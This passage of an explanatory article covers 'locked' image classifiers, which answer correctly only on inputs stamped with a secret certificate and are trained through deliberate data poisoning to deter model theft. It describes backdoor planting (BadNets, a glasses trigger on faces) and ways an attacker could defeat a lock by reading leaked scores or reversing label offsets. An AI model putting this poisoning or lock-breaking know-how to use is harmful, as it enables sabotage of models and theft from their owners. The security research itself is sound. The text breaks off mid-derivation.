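# Locking a classifier with a secret certificate pattern: poisoned training data as access control

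## Classifiers, poisoned training data and the theft of models

A locked classifier is a machine-learning model that answers correctly only when its input carries a secret pattern, called a certificate. The certificate may be as small as a few bright pixels in the corner of a photograph, and without them the model misclassifies the photograph. The owner builds the lock by tampering with the model's training data, a technique that attackers usually use for sabotage, and hopes this will make a stolen copy useless.

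### Scores, training and accuracy

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. It gives each class a score, and the class with the highest score is its answer. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in their review *Deep learning*, print one network's scores for a photograph of a Samoyed, a white dog: Samoyed 16, papillon 5.7, Pomeranian 2.7, Arctic fox 1.0, down to white wolf and Siberian husky at 0.4. The network's answer is "Samoyed", and the scores also rank the other classes. Many systems rescale the scores so that they add up to 1 and can be read as probabilities. Some services return all the scores and others only the winning label, which affects how much someone can learn from the answers.

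A classifier computes scores from its input using weights, adjustable numbers of which a large network may have hundreds of millions. To train the network, the owner collects examples and labels each with its class. The training program takes a few examples at a time and measures the error, which is how far the scores are from the correct ones according to the labels. It then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The program repeats this until the error stops falling. The labels are its only standard of correctness, so if a picture of a cat is labelled "ship", it adjusts the weights towards classifying that picture as a ship.

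The owner measures the trained network's accuracy as the share of examples it labels correctly in a test set, which is kept out of training. Every experiment on locks compares accuracy with two reference points. Baseline accuracy is what a given network scores after normal training, with no lock. Chance accuracy is what blind guessing scores, which is 1/K when there are K equally common classes. A good lock keeps accuracy near the baseline for people with the certificate and near chance for everyone else. The target for everyone else is chance rather than zero because a model scores at chance when its answers are unrelated to the input.

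Researchers have tested locks mostly on a few public image sets.

| Image set | What the pictures show | Classes | Chance accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, in grey | 10 | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs of animals and vehicles | 10 | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | photographs of the same size, more kinds of object | 100 | 1% |
| SVHN | digits from house numbers, photographed in the street | 10 | 10% |
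| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 43 | 2.3% |
| Pets | breeds of cat and dog | 37 | 2.7% |
| ImageNet | web photographs of all sorts of things | 1,000 | 0.1% |

Some of these figures need care. Both CIFAR sets have equal numbers of images in each class. The CIFAR-10 test set has exactly 1,000 per class (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*), so a model that always gives the same answer scores 10%. SVHN and GTSRB are uneven, and always naming the most common class scores nearly 20% on SVHN and about 6% on GTSRB. *ActiveDaemon* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024), which describes a lock with an almost invisible certificate, used only 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, so chance accuracy is 0.25%.

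### Data poisoning and the ordinary backdoor

A model learns from the labels it is trained on even when they are wrong, so anyone who controls some of the examples has some control over the model. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as inserting or modifying training samples. The crudest kind flips labels to ruin the model for everybody. A backdoor is more selective. It is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger.

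Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, gave one of the first demonstrations, on a network that names the person in a photograph. Their data consisted of about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, taken from YouTube videos. They pasted the same pair of glasses onto 57 face images from outside the training data, labelled all 57 with the name of one randomly chosen person, and added them to it. The trained network gave that person's name to about 90% of faces with the glasses, whoever was wearing them. Its accuracy on ordinary faces was between 97.5% and 98.0%, compared with 97.83% for the same network trained without the poisoned images.

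So roughly one bad image in ten thousand was enough, and the usual accuracy test could not reveal it. The 57 images shared the glasses, and their label depended on the glasses rather than the face, so the easiest way for training to reduce the error on those images was to associate the glasses with the label. Some patterns worked better than others. In a variant, Chen and colleagues added the glasses to the training images at a fifth of full strength and used them at full strength in the attack. With 57 images, purple sunglasses still succeeded more than 90% of the time, while a large pair of black-framed glasses succeeded 7.25% of the time. The researchers suspect that the sunglasses did better because they cover more of the face.

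They also tried a few other pairs of glasses, and these never set off the backdoor. That is encouraging for using such a pattern as a key, but it is weak evidence because they did not search systematically for something else that would set it off.

### The reversal

An ordinary backdoor leaves normal inputs alone and misdirects the stamped ones. The lock spoils normal inputs and serves the stamped ones.

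| | Ordinary input | Input with the secret pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Normal classifier | right answer | usually still the right answer |
| Classifier with a backdoor | right answer | the class the attacker chose |
| Locked classifier | wrong answer | right answer |

*Graph Neural Backdoor* (2024), a survey of backdoors in graph neural networks, describes the same reversal, in which correct output depends on the trigger and the trigger can therefore serve as an access token for the model. Ren, Wu and colleagues (2021) built such a lock for image classifiers, called M-LOCK, in *Automatically Lock Your Neural Networks When You're Away*. Their normally trained network labelled 98.45% of MNIST test digits correctly. One locked version labelled 98.32% correctly when the digits carried the certificate (its authorised accuracy) and 8.85% when they did not (its unauthorised accuracy).

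A certificate has to do more than a trigger. A trigger only has to produce one fixed answer, so the classifier can ignore the rest of the picture, whereas a certificate has to restore the classifier's full ability, so that it labels a stamped cat as a cat and a stamped ship as a ship. Locking a classifier may also take more poisoned data. NIST notes that spoiling a model for everyone by flipping labels may require a large percentage of bad examples, which is a serious obstacle for an intruder but not for an owner who prepares the entire training set.

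A lock is harder to keep secret than a backdoor, however. The face-recognition backdoor was hard to notice because accuracy on normal inputs barely changed. The first person to try a locked model on a few ordinary pictures will discover the lock, and from then on only the certificate is secret. A backdoor attacker also has to tamper with data twice, first to poison the training set and later to put the trigger into the input. With a lock, the paying customer takes over the second step and has to stamp every picture before the model is of any use.

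### What owners fear

Training a good classifier takes a lot of data, hardware and research time, but anyone with access to the finished weights file can copy it in moments. In their M-LOCK paper, Ren and colleagues raise the concern that people will use a model without paying for it. The ActiveDaemon paper adds that someone who gets into a paid service illicitly can resell the access at a lower price. The file itself may also leak. Companies that lack the computing power or expertise to train on their own private data hire outside providers to do it. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *ModelLock* that a provider may have a commercial reason to pass the model to a competitor. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) observe in *Authority Backdoor* that an insider with access to a running model can duplicate it.

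Model extraction, the imitation of a model through queries, requires no access to the model's file. The imitator sends inputs to the service, records the answers and trains a new network on the pairs. According to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025), the imitator has to pick a suitable network design and gather the answers efficiently. The inputs need not come from the owner's data. *DivQAT* (2025) describes KnockoffNets, an attack that clones image classifiers with random, publicly available data and does better than more elaborate methods. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that, with enough queries, the clone can reach an accuracy similar to the original's.

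An imitator, though, copies the model's answers, whether or not they are correct. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) points out that extraction is scored by agreement with the target model, which need not mean agreement with the correct label. Someone who queries a locked classifier with ordinary pictures collects wrong answers, and so should end up with an accurate copy of a useless model. Owners can count on this only if the wrong answers reveal nothing about the right ones.

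The established remedy against theft is the watermark. One common kind is a backdoor that the owner plants on purpose, by training the model to give a preset answer whenever the input contains a secret mark. If a suspicious model turns up on the market, the owner feeds it marked inputs, and the preset answers show where it came from. This may help in a dispute over ownership, but only after the theft and only if the owner finds the copy, which works as well as the original in the meantime. The proof can also be challenged. Gao and colleagues note that a thief can add a second watermark, making it hard to establish which came first. Fingerprinting, a related family of methods, can trace a leaked copy to the customer who received it or show that two models are the same, but it does not stop the copy from working.

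A password acts in advance, but it protects the server and not the weights. Anyone who copies the weights to a private machine can run the model without the password, and so can anyone with a model that the owner shipped to work offline, for instance in a vehicle's camera. The lock is attractive because its check is in the weights, so every copy includes it. An owner can also combine the lock with the older measures by putting a locked and watermarked model behind a password.

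### Who attacks the lock

How good a lock is depends on who is trying to open it, and two opponents matter throughout.

The query-only outsider can send inputs and read outputs but has neither the weights nor the certificate. NIST calls this a black-box attacker. The attacker is in a weak position because every attempt goes through the owner's service, where the owner can count queries, charge for them or cut them off.

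Yang and colleagues design their lock against an opponent who has a complete copy of the model but lacks the certificate and the hardware device that generates it. This opponent can run the model unobserved as often as they like, trace how the scores respond to each pixel of the input, and retrain the weights. Yang and colleagues add that a realistic opponent knows about the lock and uses optimisation to search for a pattern that opens it. The search needs some ordinary images with their true labels to test whether a candidate pattern works. Such images are easy to get for traffic signs or dog breeds, but much harder to get for private medical scans.

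The case for locking a classifier depends on stopping people who hold a copy of the model. A watermark doesn't prevent them from using the copy, and they can run it without a password. A lock that stopped only outsiders who can send queries but have no copy would add little to a well-kept password.

Both opponents lack the certificate, but either may come across a few inputs that carry it. Customers stamp every picture they submit, and some of those pictures may end up in a log, a shared folder or an intercepted message. How much an opponent can learn from these pictures depends on the design of the certificate. In the ActiveDaemon paper, Ren and colleagues criticise their own earlier M-LOCK because every certified image carries the same fixed pattern, which an attacker who obtains several of them can easily spot and extract.

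## How the lock is trained into the classifier

To use M-LOCK, the owner edits the training set and then trains as usual. The method needs no special software and no change to the network. Ren and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described it in a 2021 preprint and a 2022 journal article.

### The recipe

The owner takes four steps:

1. Split the training images at random into two equal halves.
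2. Stamp the certificate on every image in the first half, and keep the true labels.
3. Leave the images in the second half as they are, and give them false labels.
4. Put the halves back together and train an ordinary network on the mixture.

The owner splits CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images in half and adds the certificate, say a few bright pixels in the bottom right corner, to each image in the first half. These images keep their correct labels, so a cat is still labeled "cat". In the second half, the owner leaves the images untouched but changes their labels. The simplest rule gives every image in this half the same label. If the owner picks "ship", every cat, dog and truck is labeled "ship", and only the real ships keep a correct label.

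Each photograph is in only one half of the training data, so the network never trains on the same cat both with and without the certificate stamp. It trains on thousands of stamped cats labelled "cat" and thousands of other, unstamped cats labelled "ship". Stamped cats shift the weights towards "cat" and unstamped ones towards "ship", until a single set of weights produces both results. Ren and colleagues suggest that the owner can then release the model publicly and charge for the certificate.

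With this label rule and a certificate of a few bright pixels, M-LOCK correctly labelled 89.5% of certified CIFAR-10 test images, compared with a baseline of 89.8%, and 10.2% of ordinary ones. A classifier that always answers "ship" would score 10%, so the accuracy on ordinary images is almost exactly what the false labels were meant to produce.

The preprint is rough. It gives the MNIST baseline as 99.5% in the text and 98.45% in the table, and one accuracy figure still reads "xx.x%". But in the ActiveDaemon paper, where the group compared M-LOCK with newer locks, M-LOCK's CIFAR-10 figures are within one percentage point of those in the preprint's table.

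The lock also adds nothing to the size of the model. In the ActiveDaemon paper, Ren and colleagues count 9.3 million weights and 428 million operations for M-LOCK's network, with or without the lock. A competing lock that inserts extra layers increased another network from 2.5 million weights to 9.0 million. Training need not take longer either. Ren and colleagues trained their ActiveDaemon networks for 120 passes through the data, the same number as for the unlocked networks.

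### Earlier locks

M-LOCK had predecessors. *Turn Passive to Active* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists 17 schemes meant to prevent unauthorised use instead of proving theft afterwards. It places M-LOCK among the nine that can distinguish customers from outsiders but not one customer from another.

Ren and colleagues credit *Deep-Lock* (2020) with posing the problem. Deep-Lock uses a secret key to scramble every weight of a finished network, using substitution tables borrowed from cryptography. Without the key, the model's accuracy collapses. M-LOCK instead applies its certificate to the input and leaves the trained weights unchanged.

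A much closer precedent is Chen and Wu's *Protect Your Deep Neural Networks from Piracy* (2018), which proposed giving authorised users a module that adds a slight disturbance to each image. They trained the classifier to label the processed images correctly and the raw ones wrongly. In the simplest version, the owner draws one random pattern beforehand and adds it to every image, so the pattern effectively serves as a certificate. M-LOCK's claim to be the first to raise the question of users' legitimacy is therefore hard to sustain. Its novelty is that it works through labels alone, so the owner can use any standard training program instead of the special training objective that Chen and Wu had to write.

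### The training objective

The error that training lowers is usually the cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the labelled class. If the label is "cat" and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, the cross-entropy is 0.11. At a probability of 0.1 it is 2.30, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

The error of a locked classifier has two parts:

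error = CE(f(x + c), y) + λ · CE(f(x′), y′)

CE stands for cross-entropy and f for the network. In the first term, x is an image from the stamped half, c is the certificate and y is the true label. In the second, x′ is an image from the other half and y′ is its false label. The program sums both terms over all the images, and the number λ sets the weight of the second term. M-LOCK trains on both halves in the ordinary way, which amounts to setting λ to 1.

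Yang and colleagues write out this weighted sum in Authority Backdoor (AAAI 2026). They pick the false labels at random from the wrong classes. A larger λ raises the penalty for failing to match those labels, which discourages the network from using features it recognises in ordinary pictures. The formula uses cross-entropy because a program cannot train on accuracy directly. A tiny shift in one weight rarely changes the number of correct answers, so accuracy would not show which way to adjust the weight, while cross-entropy changes with every shift.

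An owner can also penalise the right answer instead of training on false labels. *Anti-piracy Framework For Deep Neural Networks*, a patent application by Wu and Chen (2020), describes an objective with three terms. The first is the usual cross-entropy on processed images. The second is the probability the network gives to a raw image's true class, which training reduces. The third, with a weight of only 0.01, keeps the disturbance faint. The application also proposes an alternative second term that rewards the network for spreading its probabilities evenly over all classes. An outsider would then get roughly a blind guess, whereas penalising the true class makes the network avoid it. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, which used the penalty, the networks labelled fewer than 1% of raw images correctly.

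ActiveDaemon's formula seems to mix the two approaches. Ren and colleagues write the error as the first term minus λ times the second, with λ set to 1, but they are unclear about which label the second term uses. Their text defines that term as the cross-entropy between the network's prediction and the true label. The minus sign then makes sense, because lowering the total means raising the error on the true label, which drives the network away from the right answer. In their step-by-step listing, however, they replace the labels of the ordinary images with false ones and feed those into the same formula. With false labels, the minus sign would work against the lock. Given an ordinary cat labelled "ship", training would drive the network away from "ship" and leave it free to answer "cat".

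ActiveDaemon's results suggest that the second term did not use the true label. If it had, the owner's choice of false label would have made no difference, but accuracy on ordinary images changed with the label rule. Accuracy should also have fallen far below chance, as it did for Wu and Chen. With one fixed false class, it was 11.3% on CIFAR-10, close to what a constant answer would score. Subtracting cross-entropy also causes a technical problem. Because cross-entropy has no upper limit, training can lower the total loss indefinitely by making answers on ordinary images worse, and may fail to learn the certified images. Wu and Chen's penalty is a probability, so it cannot fall below zero.

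So Ren and colleagues most likely trained ActiveDaemon as they had trained M-LOCK, with false labels and a plus sign. They write that the owner uses "the standard training process" on the altered data. The minus sign probably expresses their goal, which was to make the answers carry as much information as possible about the class of a certified image and as little as possible about the class of an ordinary one. Yang and colleagues do subtract a cross-entropy with true labels, but in an additional round of training meant to make the lock harder to remove.

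### What the network has to learn

The stamp appears equally often on cats, ships and every other class, so it doesn't help predict the label by itself. But it determines which label the picture's other features indicate. A cat's ears are evidence for "cat" if the stamp is there and for "ship" if it isn't.

Training leads the network to combine the stamp with the picture, because only then can the loss get close to zero. A network that recognised every picture perfectly but ignored the stamp could do no better for a cat than give "cat" and "ship" a probability of one half each, since half the cats are labelled "cat" and half "ship". Its cross-entropy loss would be 0.69 for every picture except the ships, or 0.62 on average. A network that detected the stamp but recognised nothing else would predict "ship" for every unstamped picture with no loss. For a stamped picture, it would have to give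 all ten classes a probability of one tenth, with a loss of 2.30, so its average loss would be 1.15.

Yang and colleagues compare the result to an if-else statement in a program that does the task if the certificate is present and otherwise behaves unpredictably. Some evidence for this comes from Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to a network's answer. In the ActiveDaemon paper, Ren and colleagues applied it to a network locked with M-LOCK. The highlighted area was at the bottom of an ordinary image, where the certificate would have been, but on the object in a certified image. This would be expected if the network checks for the certificate first, though the paper shows only a few example images. In ActiveDaemon's own networks, the highlight was on the object in both cases. This is harder to interpret because ActiveDaemon's certificate covers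 the whole image, so part of it always lies on the object.

Yang and colleagues examined their locked network's features, the list of numbers to which a network reduces each image just before it computes its scores. They plotted the features with t-SNE, which arranges long lists of numbers on a flat map and tries to keep similar ones together. In a normally trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, ordinary test images formed a separate cluster for each class. In the locked network the clusters overlapped, but Yang and colleagues could still make out faint class structure. They suspect that the network has learned to distinguish the classes, that training on random labels then jumbles the features, and that the certificate shifts the features so that the classes separate again.

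If they are right, the locked network still holds some of what it needs to recognise an ordinary cat, and the false answers only hide it. That would worry the owner, because someone with a copy might recover it with very little retraining. However, a t-SNE map is only a rough guide. It squeezes hundreds of dimensions into two, so classes that overlap on the map may be easy to separate in the original dimensions.

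Yang and colleagues also estimated mutual information, which measures how much the features reveal about the class. With ten equally common classes, it ranges from 0 bits for useless features to 3.3 bits for features that identify the class perfectly. They report about 0.1 bits for ordinary CIFAR-10 images in the locked network. They added up the information over 200 passes through the training data and got 108.96 for certified images and 20.17 for ordinary ones. By their calculation, the locked network retained over 87% of a normal network's total for certified images and lost over 83% of it for ordinary ones.

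The comparison between certified and ordinary images is more convincing than the figure of 0.1 bits. Dividing the total for ordinary images by 200 passes gives 0.1 bits a pass, which matches the reported value. The same calculation gives only 0.54 bits for certified images. But the network labels 94% of certified test images correctly, which requires its features to carry at least 2.8 bits. The estimate therefore seems to miss most of the information in certified images, and it may miss a good deal in ordinary ones too. Yang and colleagues do not explain how they made the estimate. The numbers support the view that the certificate makes far more information available, but they do not show how much an outsider could get from the features without it.

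Yang and colleagues list the mechanism as a limitation of their work, writing that it "remains unclear". They leave it to future research to explain how the objective produces the jumbled state and how the certificate undoes it.

### Why one network and not three

In the M-LOCK preprint, Ren and colleagues asked whether a single network could detect the certificate, answer correctly when it is present and answer falsely when it is absent, with only its weights changed. They rejected a more obvious design, in which the owner trains one classifier on true labels and another on false ones, and a small detector looks for the certificate and passes on the answer of one or the other. A thief with a copy could remove the detector and the false classifier, leaving a normal classifier that needs no certificate.

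The thought experiment comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, one of the first studies of backdoors. They wanted a single network for a different reason. Their attacker trains a model for a customer who has already specified its layout, so the attacker cannot add any parts. They showed that one network is enough by training a digit classifier to answer correctly on ordinary digits and to name the next digit when the trigger was in the corner, so that a 3 with the trigger became a 4. It made mistakes on 0.48% of ordinary digits and 0.56% of triggered ones, while the same network without a backdoor made mistakes on 0.50% of ordinary digits. Swapping the two behaviors, so that triggered digits get the correct answer and ordinary digits get the next one, makes this classifier an M-LOCK.

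M-LOCK's accuracy confirms that the reversed version works too. But the argument against three networks also assumes that nobody can separate the true classifier, the false one and the detector once they share the same weights. Accuracy cannot test that assumption, and Ren and colleagues' preprint reports no attempt to separate them.

The BadNets experiments give some reason for doubt. In the digit classifiers, Gu and colleagues found that a few of the first layer's filters, the small grids of weights that a network slides across an image, served only to recognise the trigger. In a classifier for American traffic signs they found no such filters, but three groups of neurons in a later layer became active only when the trigger was present. Training alone had produced something like a detector, which they adjusted by multiplying the weights feeding those neurons by 20. They then retrained the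 last layers of the network on Swedish signs. Compared with leaving the neurons alone, the adjustment lowered accuracy on signs with the trigger from 61.6% to 45.1%. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary signs from 74.9% to 68.3%, so the detector was not entirely separate from the rest of the network.

A thief would find this harder to exploit in a lock. Gu and colleagues located the neurons by comparing the network's activity on images with and without the trigger, but a thief who has a copy of the network and no certificate has only images without the trigger. Deleting the neurons would not help either. Removing the detector from the three-network design leaves a working normal classifier, whereas a single locked network gives wrong answers when its detector neurons are silent. The thief would have to force those neurons into the state that the certificate produces, without ever having observed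 that state.

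## Which wrong answers the locked classifier gives

The owner has to pick a false label for every unstamped training image. The rule for picking it, called the label rule, determines which wrong answers an outsider gets and how much the outsider can learn from them. Researchers have mainly used five label rules. The examples are for CIFAR-10, whose classes are, in order, airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, and truck.

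| Label rule | Label on an unstamped cat | "False" labels that are true by accident |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed class | always the same, say "ship" | 1 in 10 |
| Next class | "deer" | none |
| Random class | any of the ten | 1 in 10 |
| Random wrong class | any of the nine others | none |
| Added class | an eleventh class to which no picture belongs | none |

In the M-LOCK preprint, Ren and colleagues tried a fixed class, the next class and a random class as the label. Under the next-class rule, the last class is followed by the first, so a truck is labelled an airplane. They describe the random label only as "uncertain", but they seem to have drawn it from all the classes, including the true one. Yang and colleagues exclude the true class in Authority Backdoor, and Gao and colleagues add a class in ModelLock.

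### Accuracy under each rule

Each pair below gives M-LOCK's authorised and then unauthorised accuracy, in per cent, with a certificate of a few bright pixels. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes.

| Image set | Baseline | Fixed class | Next class | Random class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.5 | 98.3 / 8.9 | 98.4 / 0.1 | 98.5 / 9.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.5 | 88.9 / 12.0 | 89.9 / 0.7 | 89.8 / 9.7 |
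| CIFAR-10 | 89.8 | 89.5 / 10.2 | 89.9 / 1.5 | 90.4 / 8.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.0 | 68.3 / 1.0 | 68.8 / 0.4 | 69.8 / 2.6 |
| SVHN | 95.8 | 94.5 / 9.1 | 95.5 / 0.9 | 94.9 / 9.9 |
| GTSRB | 98.2 | 86.3 / 6.3 | 87.0 / 2.0 | 96.3 / 49.4 |

On the first five sets, the choice of rule hardly affects authorised users' accuracy, which stays within two percentage points of the baseline. Outsiders get roughly chance accuracy under the fixed and random rules, and almost nothing right under the next-class rule.

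On traffic signs, by contrast, the classifier locked under the random rule still labelled 49.4% of uncertified signs correctly. The figure was 46.4% with M-LOCK's other certificate, a small pattern of bright pixels, and 55.0% when Ren and colleagues pasted those pixels at random positions, so the result was not a fluke of one run. Yet Ren and colleagues write in the preprint that all three versions misclassified more than 90% of uncertified signs. That is true of the fixed and next-class rules, but under the random rule the classifier got only about half of them wrong, which is too few to lock it for most purposes.

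The other two rules blocked unauthorised users, but authorised accuracy on traffic signs fell 7 to 12 points below the baseline, depending on the certificate. In their later ActiveDaemon paper, Ren and colleagues report that M-LOCK achieved 95.8% accuracy on signs with the certificate and 3.0% on signs without it. This pair of figures matches none of the preprint's six results for certificates in a fixed position. They may have retrained it with better settings.

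The ActiveDaemon paper also directly compares four label rules on newer networks. Ren and colleagues report the drop in accuracy, and subtraction gives the accuracies (authorised, then unauthorised, in per cent).

| Label rule | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 400 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed class | 92.4 / 11.3 | 72.9 / 2.3 | 75.4 / 1.9 |
| Random class | 92.2 / 12.4 | 72.3 / 2.8 | 74.9 / 2.8 |
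| Next class | 93.7 / 2.4 | 72.9 / 1.9 | 75.6 / 1.4 |
| One of five labels "in order" | 92.8 / 3.7 | 72.6 / 1.8 | 75.5 / 1.0 |

The ImageNet column needs some caution, because elsewhere the same paper gives unauthorised accuracy under the fixed-class rule as 0.24% and as about 0.15%. Ren and colleagues also don't explain how the five-label rule assigns its labels. Still, judged by the gap between authorised and unauthorised accuracy, which is the usual measure, the next-class and five-label rules do best on all three image sets. Ren and colleagues nevertheless advise owners to use the fixed class or the random class.

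### Accuracy below chance

Their reason is that a classifier with accuracy below chance may leak more about the right answers than one at chance. Answers unrelated to the pictures score at chance. Accuracy of 2.4% on CIFAR-10 is far below the 10% expected by chance, so the classifier must in some sense recognise the true class to avoid it so reliably.

The next-class rule is the extreme case. A network that has learned it perfectly labels every ordinary picture of a cat "deer" and every deer "dog". An outsider who notices this can move each answer back by one class and get the correct label every time. Networks can learn the rule very well. Moving the BadNets digit classifier's answers back by one would have given the correct label for more than 99% of triggered digits. Scrambling the order of the classes wouldn't help the owner much, since an outsider needs only one labelled picture of each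 class, ten in all for CIFAR-10, to work out the whole conversion table.

Mutual information, which Yang and colleagues estimated for features, can be calculated exactly for answers that follow a known rule. It is the uncertainty H before seeing the answer minus the average uncertainty afterwards:

information = H(true class) − H(true class | answer)

For ten equally common classes, the initial uncertainty is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. If the classifier follows its rule exactly, its answers reveal the following amounts of information.

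| Label rule | Classes still possible after the answer | Information in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed class | 10 | 0 bits |
| Next class | 1 | 3.32 bits |
| Random class | 10 | 0 bits |
| Random wrong class | 9 | log₂ 10 − log₂ 9 = 0.15 bits |
| Added class | 10 | 0 bits |

The 0.15 bits are also the least that any lock can reveal if it always outputs a real class and never the right one, because the outsider can at least rule out that class. Always outputting the added class also gives zero accuracy, but it reveals nothing about the right class because no picture belongs to the added one.

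For the random wrong class, 0.15 bits is the best case. It assumes that the classifier makes a new random choice among the nine wrong classes each time, but a real network always gives the same picture the same answer. If the network tends to label cats "dog" and ships "truck", an attacker can learn more from its answers. Ren and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit such regularities by grouping ordinary images by the answers they receive and comparing the groups with the output of an unprotected model.

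A locked classifier with chance accuracy can also reveal the true class. A lock that labels ships correctly and rotates the other nine classes among themselves scores exactly 10% on CIFAR-10, but its answers reveal all 3.32 bits of information about the class. Readers therefore can't tell how much an outsider learns from a paper that reports only unauthorised accuracy. The researchers would have to publish the full table of which answers each true class received.

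Yang and colleagues aim to push unauthorised accuracy towards zero, so they count their 6.02% on CIFAR-10 as better than the 10.1% and 10.9% of two rival locks. By the argument above, the rivals did better because their results are closer to chance, which is 10% on a dataset with ten classes.

### What the scores can give away

An outsider who sees all the scores may find the truth among them even when the winning answer is useless.

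Under the random-wrong-class rule, an unstamped picture labelled "truck" is certainly not a truck, so each label correctly rules out one class. Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning from Complementary Labels*, called these complementary labels and studied them for a different purpose, which was to make data cheaper to collect. An annotator can answer "Is this a truck?" faster than choose from a long list, and each "no" yields a complementary label. They proved that, with a suitable measure of error, a classifier trained only on random wrong labels approaches the best classifier its design allows as the data grow. In their experiments, a linear classifier with 500 training images per MNIST digit reached 56% to 59% accuracy on ten digits and about 95% on only three.

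Ishida and colleagues needed a special error measure, while a lock uses ordinary cross-entropy. Lin and Lin (2022), in *Reduction from Complementary-Label Learning to Probability Estimates*, deal with that case. The expected cross-entropy for a given kind of picture is

−Σ q(k) · log p(k)

where q(k) is how often label k occurs on such pictures and p(k) is the probability the network gives it. It is smallest when p equals q. For an unstamped cat, "cat" never occurs and each of the other nine labels occurs one time in nine. The ideal network therefore gives "cat" a probability of 0 and everything else 0.11. Its winning answer is always wrong, but its lowest score always marks the right class. The answer carries 0.15 bits and the list of scores carries all 3.32.

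Lin and Lin show that when wrong labels are spread evenly, their decoding method amounts to picking the class with the lowest score. With this rule, a plain network with one hidden layer, trained with cross-entropy only on random wrong labels, correctly identified 90.2% of MNIST test digits. In the *libcll* benchmark (Ye, Mai and colleagues, 2024), the same approach scored 91.3% on MNIST and 54.4% on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy falls quickly with more classes, to 12.0% on a version of CIFAR-100 with the classes merged into 20 groups, where chance is 5%.

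None of these networks was locked. In a lock, the stamped half of the training data trains the network to raise the true class's score, and the unstamped half trains it to lower that score. Any carry-over from the stamped half would make the true class less likely to get the lowest score on unstamped inputs. There is good evidence that an outsider could still read the right answer off the lowest score of a classifier locked with random wrong labels, but this is an inference that nobody appears to have tested. The test would be easy to run because Yang and colleagues have published their code.

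Oddly, the owner can remove this signal by letting some of the false labels be true. If the rule draws from all ten classes, each label occurs equally often on every kind of picture, and the ideal scores are all 0.1. Mai, Lin and Nguyen (2026), in *CAVA*, work out the general case while studying annotators who sometimes name the true class by mistake. Suppose there are K equally common classes, the label is true with probability η, and otherwise it is any of the wrong classes with equal probability. The pictures that carry a given label are then a mixture of the average picture and pictures of that class, and the weight on the class is

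α = (Kη − 1) / (K − 1)

The label is evidence for the class it names if η is above 1/K, evidence against it if η is below 1/K, and not evidence either way if η is exactly 1/K. M-LOCK's random rule gives η = 1/K, provided it draws from all the classes, and Authority Backdoor's rule gives η = 0.

### Why random labels can leave accuracy above chance

In theory, then, the random class is the perfect rule, because neither the answer nor the scores contain any information. In practice it can go wrong, as traffic signs show.

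With ten classes and half of the images stamped, 55% of cat images in the training data are labelled "cat" and 5% are labelled with each other class. With 43 classes, the figures are about 51% and 1.2%. A network that ignores the certificate therefore does best by predicting the true class for every image, stamped or not. To fit the unstamped half as well, training has to make the network give every class about the same score when the stamp is missing, which is about 2.3% each with 43 classes.

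That leaves a 43-way tie, which a small difference in scores can break. The network has learned from the stamped half what each sign looks like. If this learning even slightly affects the scores for an unstamped sign, the right class comes out slightly ahead, and accuracy counts only which class scores highest. Random labels can't systematically counteract this effect. If each training image keeps the same random label throughout, the network can fit those labels only by memorising individual images, which gives it no guidance about new ones.

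Excluding the true class gives the owner a small margin, which shrinks as classes are added. The true class's probability must now rise from 0 to the level of the others before the classifier can choose it. By Mai and colleagues' arithmetic, if the wrong classes stay equally likely, that happens once its probability passes 1/K, where K is the number of classes. This is 10% with ten classes, 1% with 100 and 0.5% with 200. Yang and colleagues' results fit this. Their locked ResNet-18 scored 6.0% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, where chance is 10%, but 13.7% on CIFAR-100, where chance is 1%, and 5.8% on Tiny ImageNet, where chance is 0.5%. Their three other networks also went from below chance to above it.

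M-LOCK's figures offer some further support, because results under the random rule are erratic, as they should be if accidents of training decide the ties. With the patterned certificate on CIFAR-10, Ren and colleagues report accuracy of 9.4% ± 5.8 points under the random rule and 9.9% ± 0.6 points under the fixed rule. With the bright pixels at random positions, accuracy under the random rule was 26.6% on Fashion-MNIST and 1.9% on SVHN, when both should have been near 10%.

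The number of classes can't be the whole explanation. M-LOCK's random rule left only 2.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has more than twice as many classes as the traffic signs. Traffic signs are much easier to recognise, with a baseline accuracy of 98% against 69% for CIFAR-100, so more of what the network learned from stamped images may carry over to unstamped ones, though this is a guess. The gap between the top two scores would show whether near-ties are to blame, but Ren and colleagues don't report the scores.

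If they are, the fixed-class rule may only hide the same leak. Under that rule, the classifier assigns nearly 100% probability to the fixed class when shown an ordinary sign. A slight preference for the correct class can break a 43-way tie, but it can't overtake the fixed class. Unauthorised accuracy is therefore low, as intended, but the correct class may still rank second.

### A lock that amounts to an offset

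How likely is it that the second-highest score holds the truth? An ideal network locked with a fixed class would give the other classes exactly zero, and their order would mean nothing. Real networks never get that far, and the simplest way to build such a lock leaves the order intact. A linear classifier shows this most clearly. It computes the score of class k as

s_k(x) = w_k · x + b_k

where x is the list of pixel values, w_k holds one weight per pixel and b_k is a constant, the offset. Let the certificate c be added to pixels that have the same value in every ordinary picture. On MNIST this is realistic, since Ren and colleagues checked that the bottom right corner is always dark. A stamped picture then has the score

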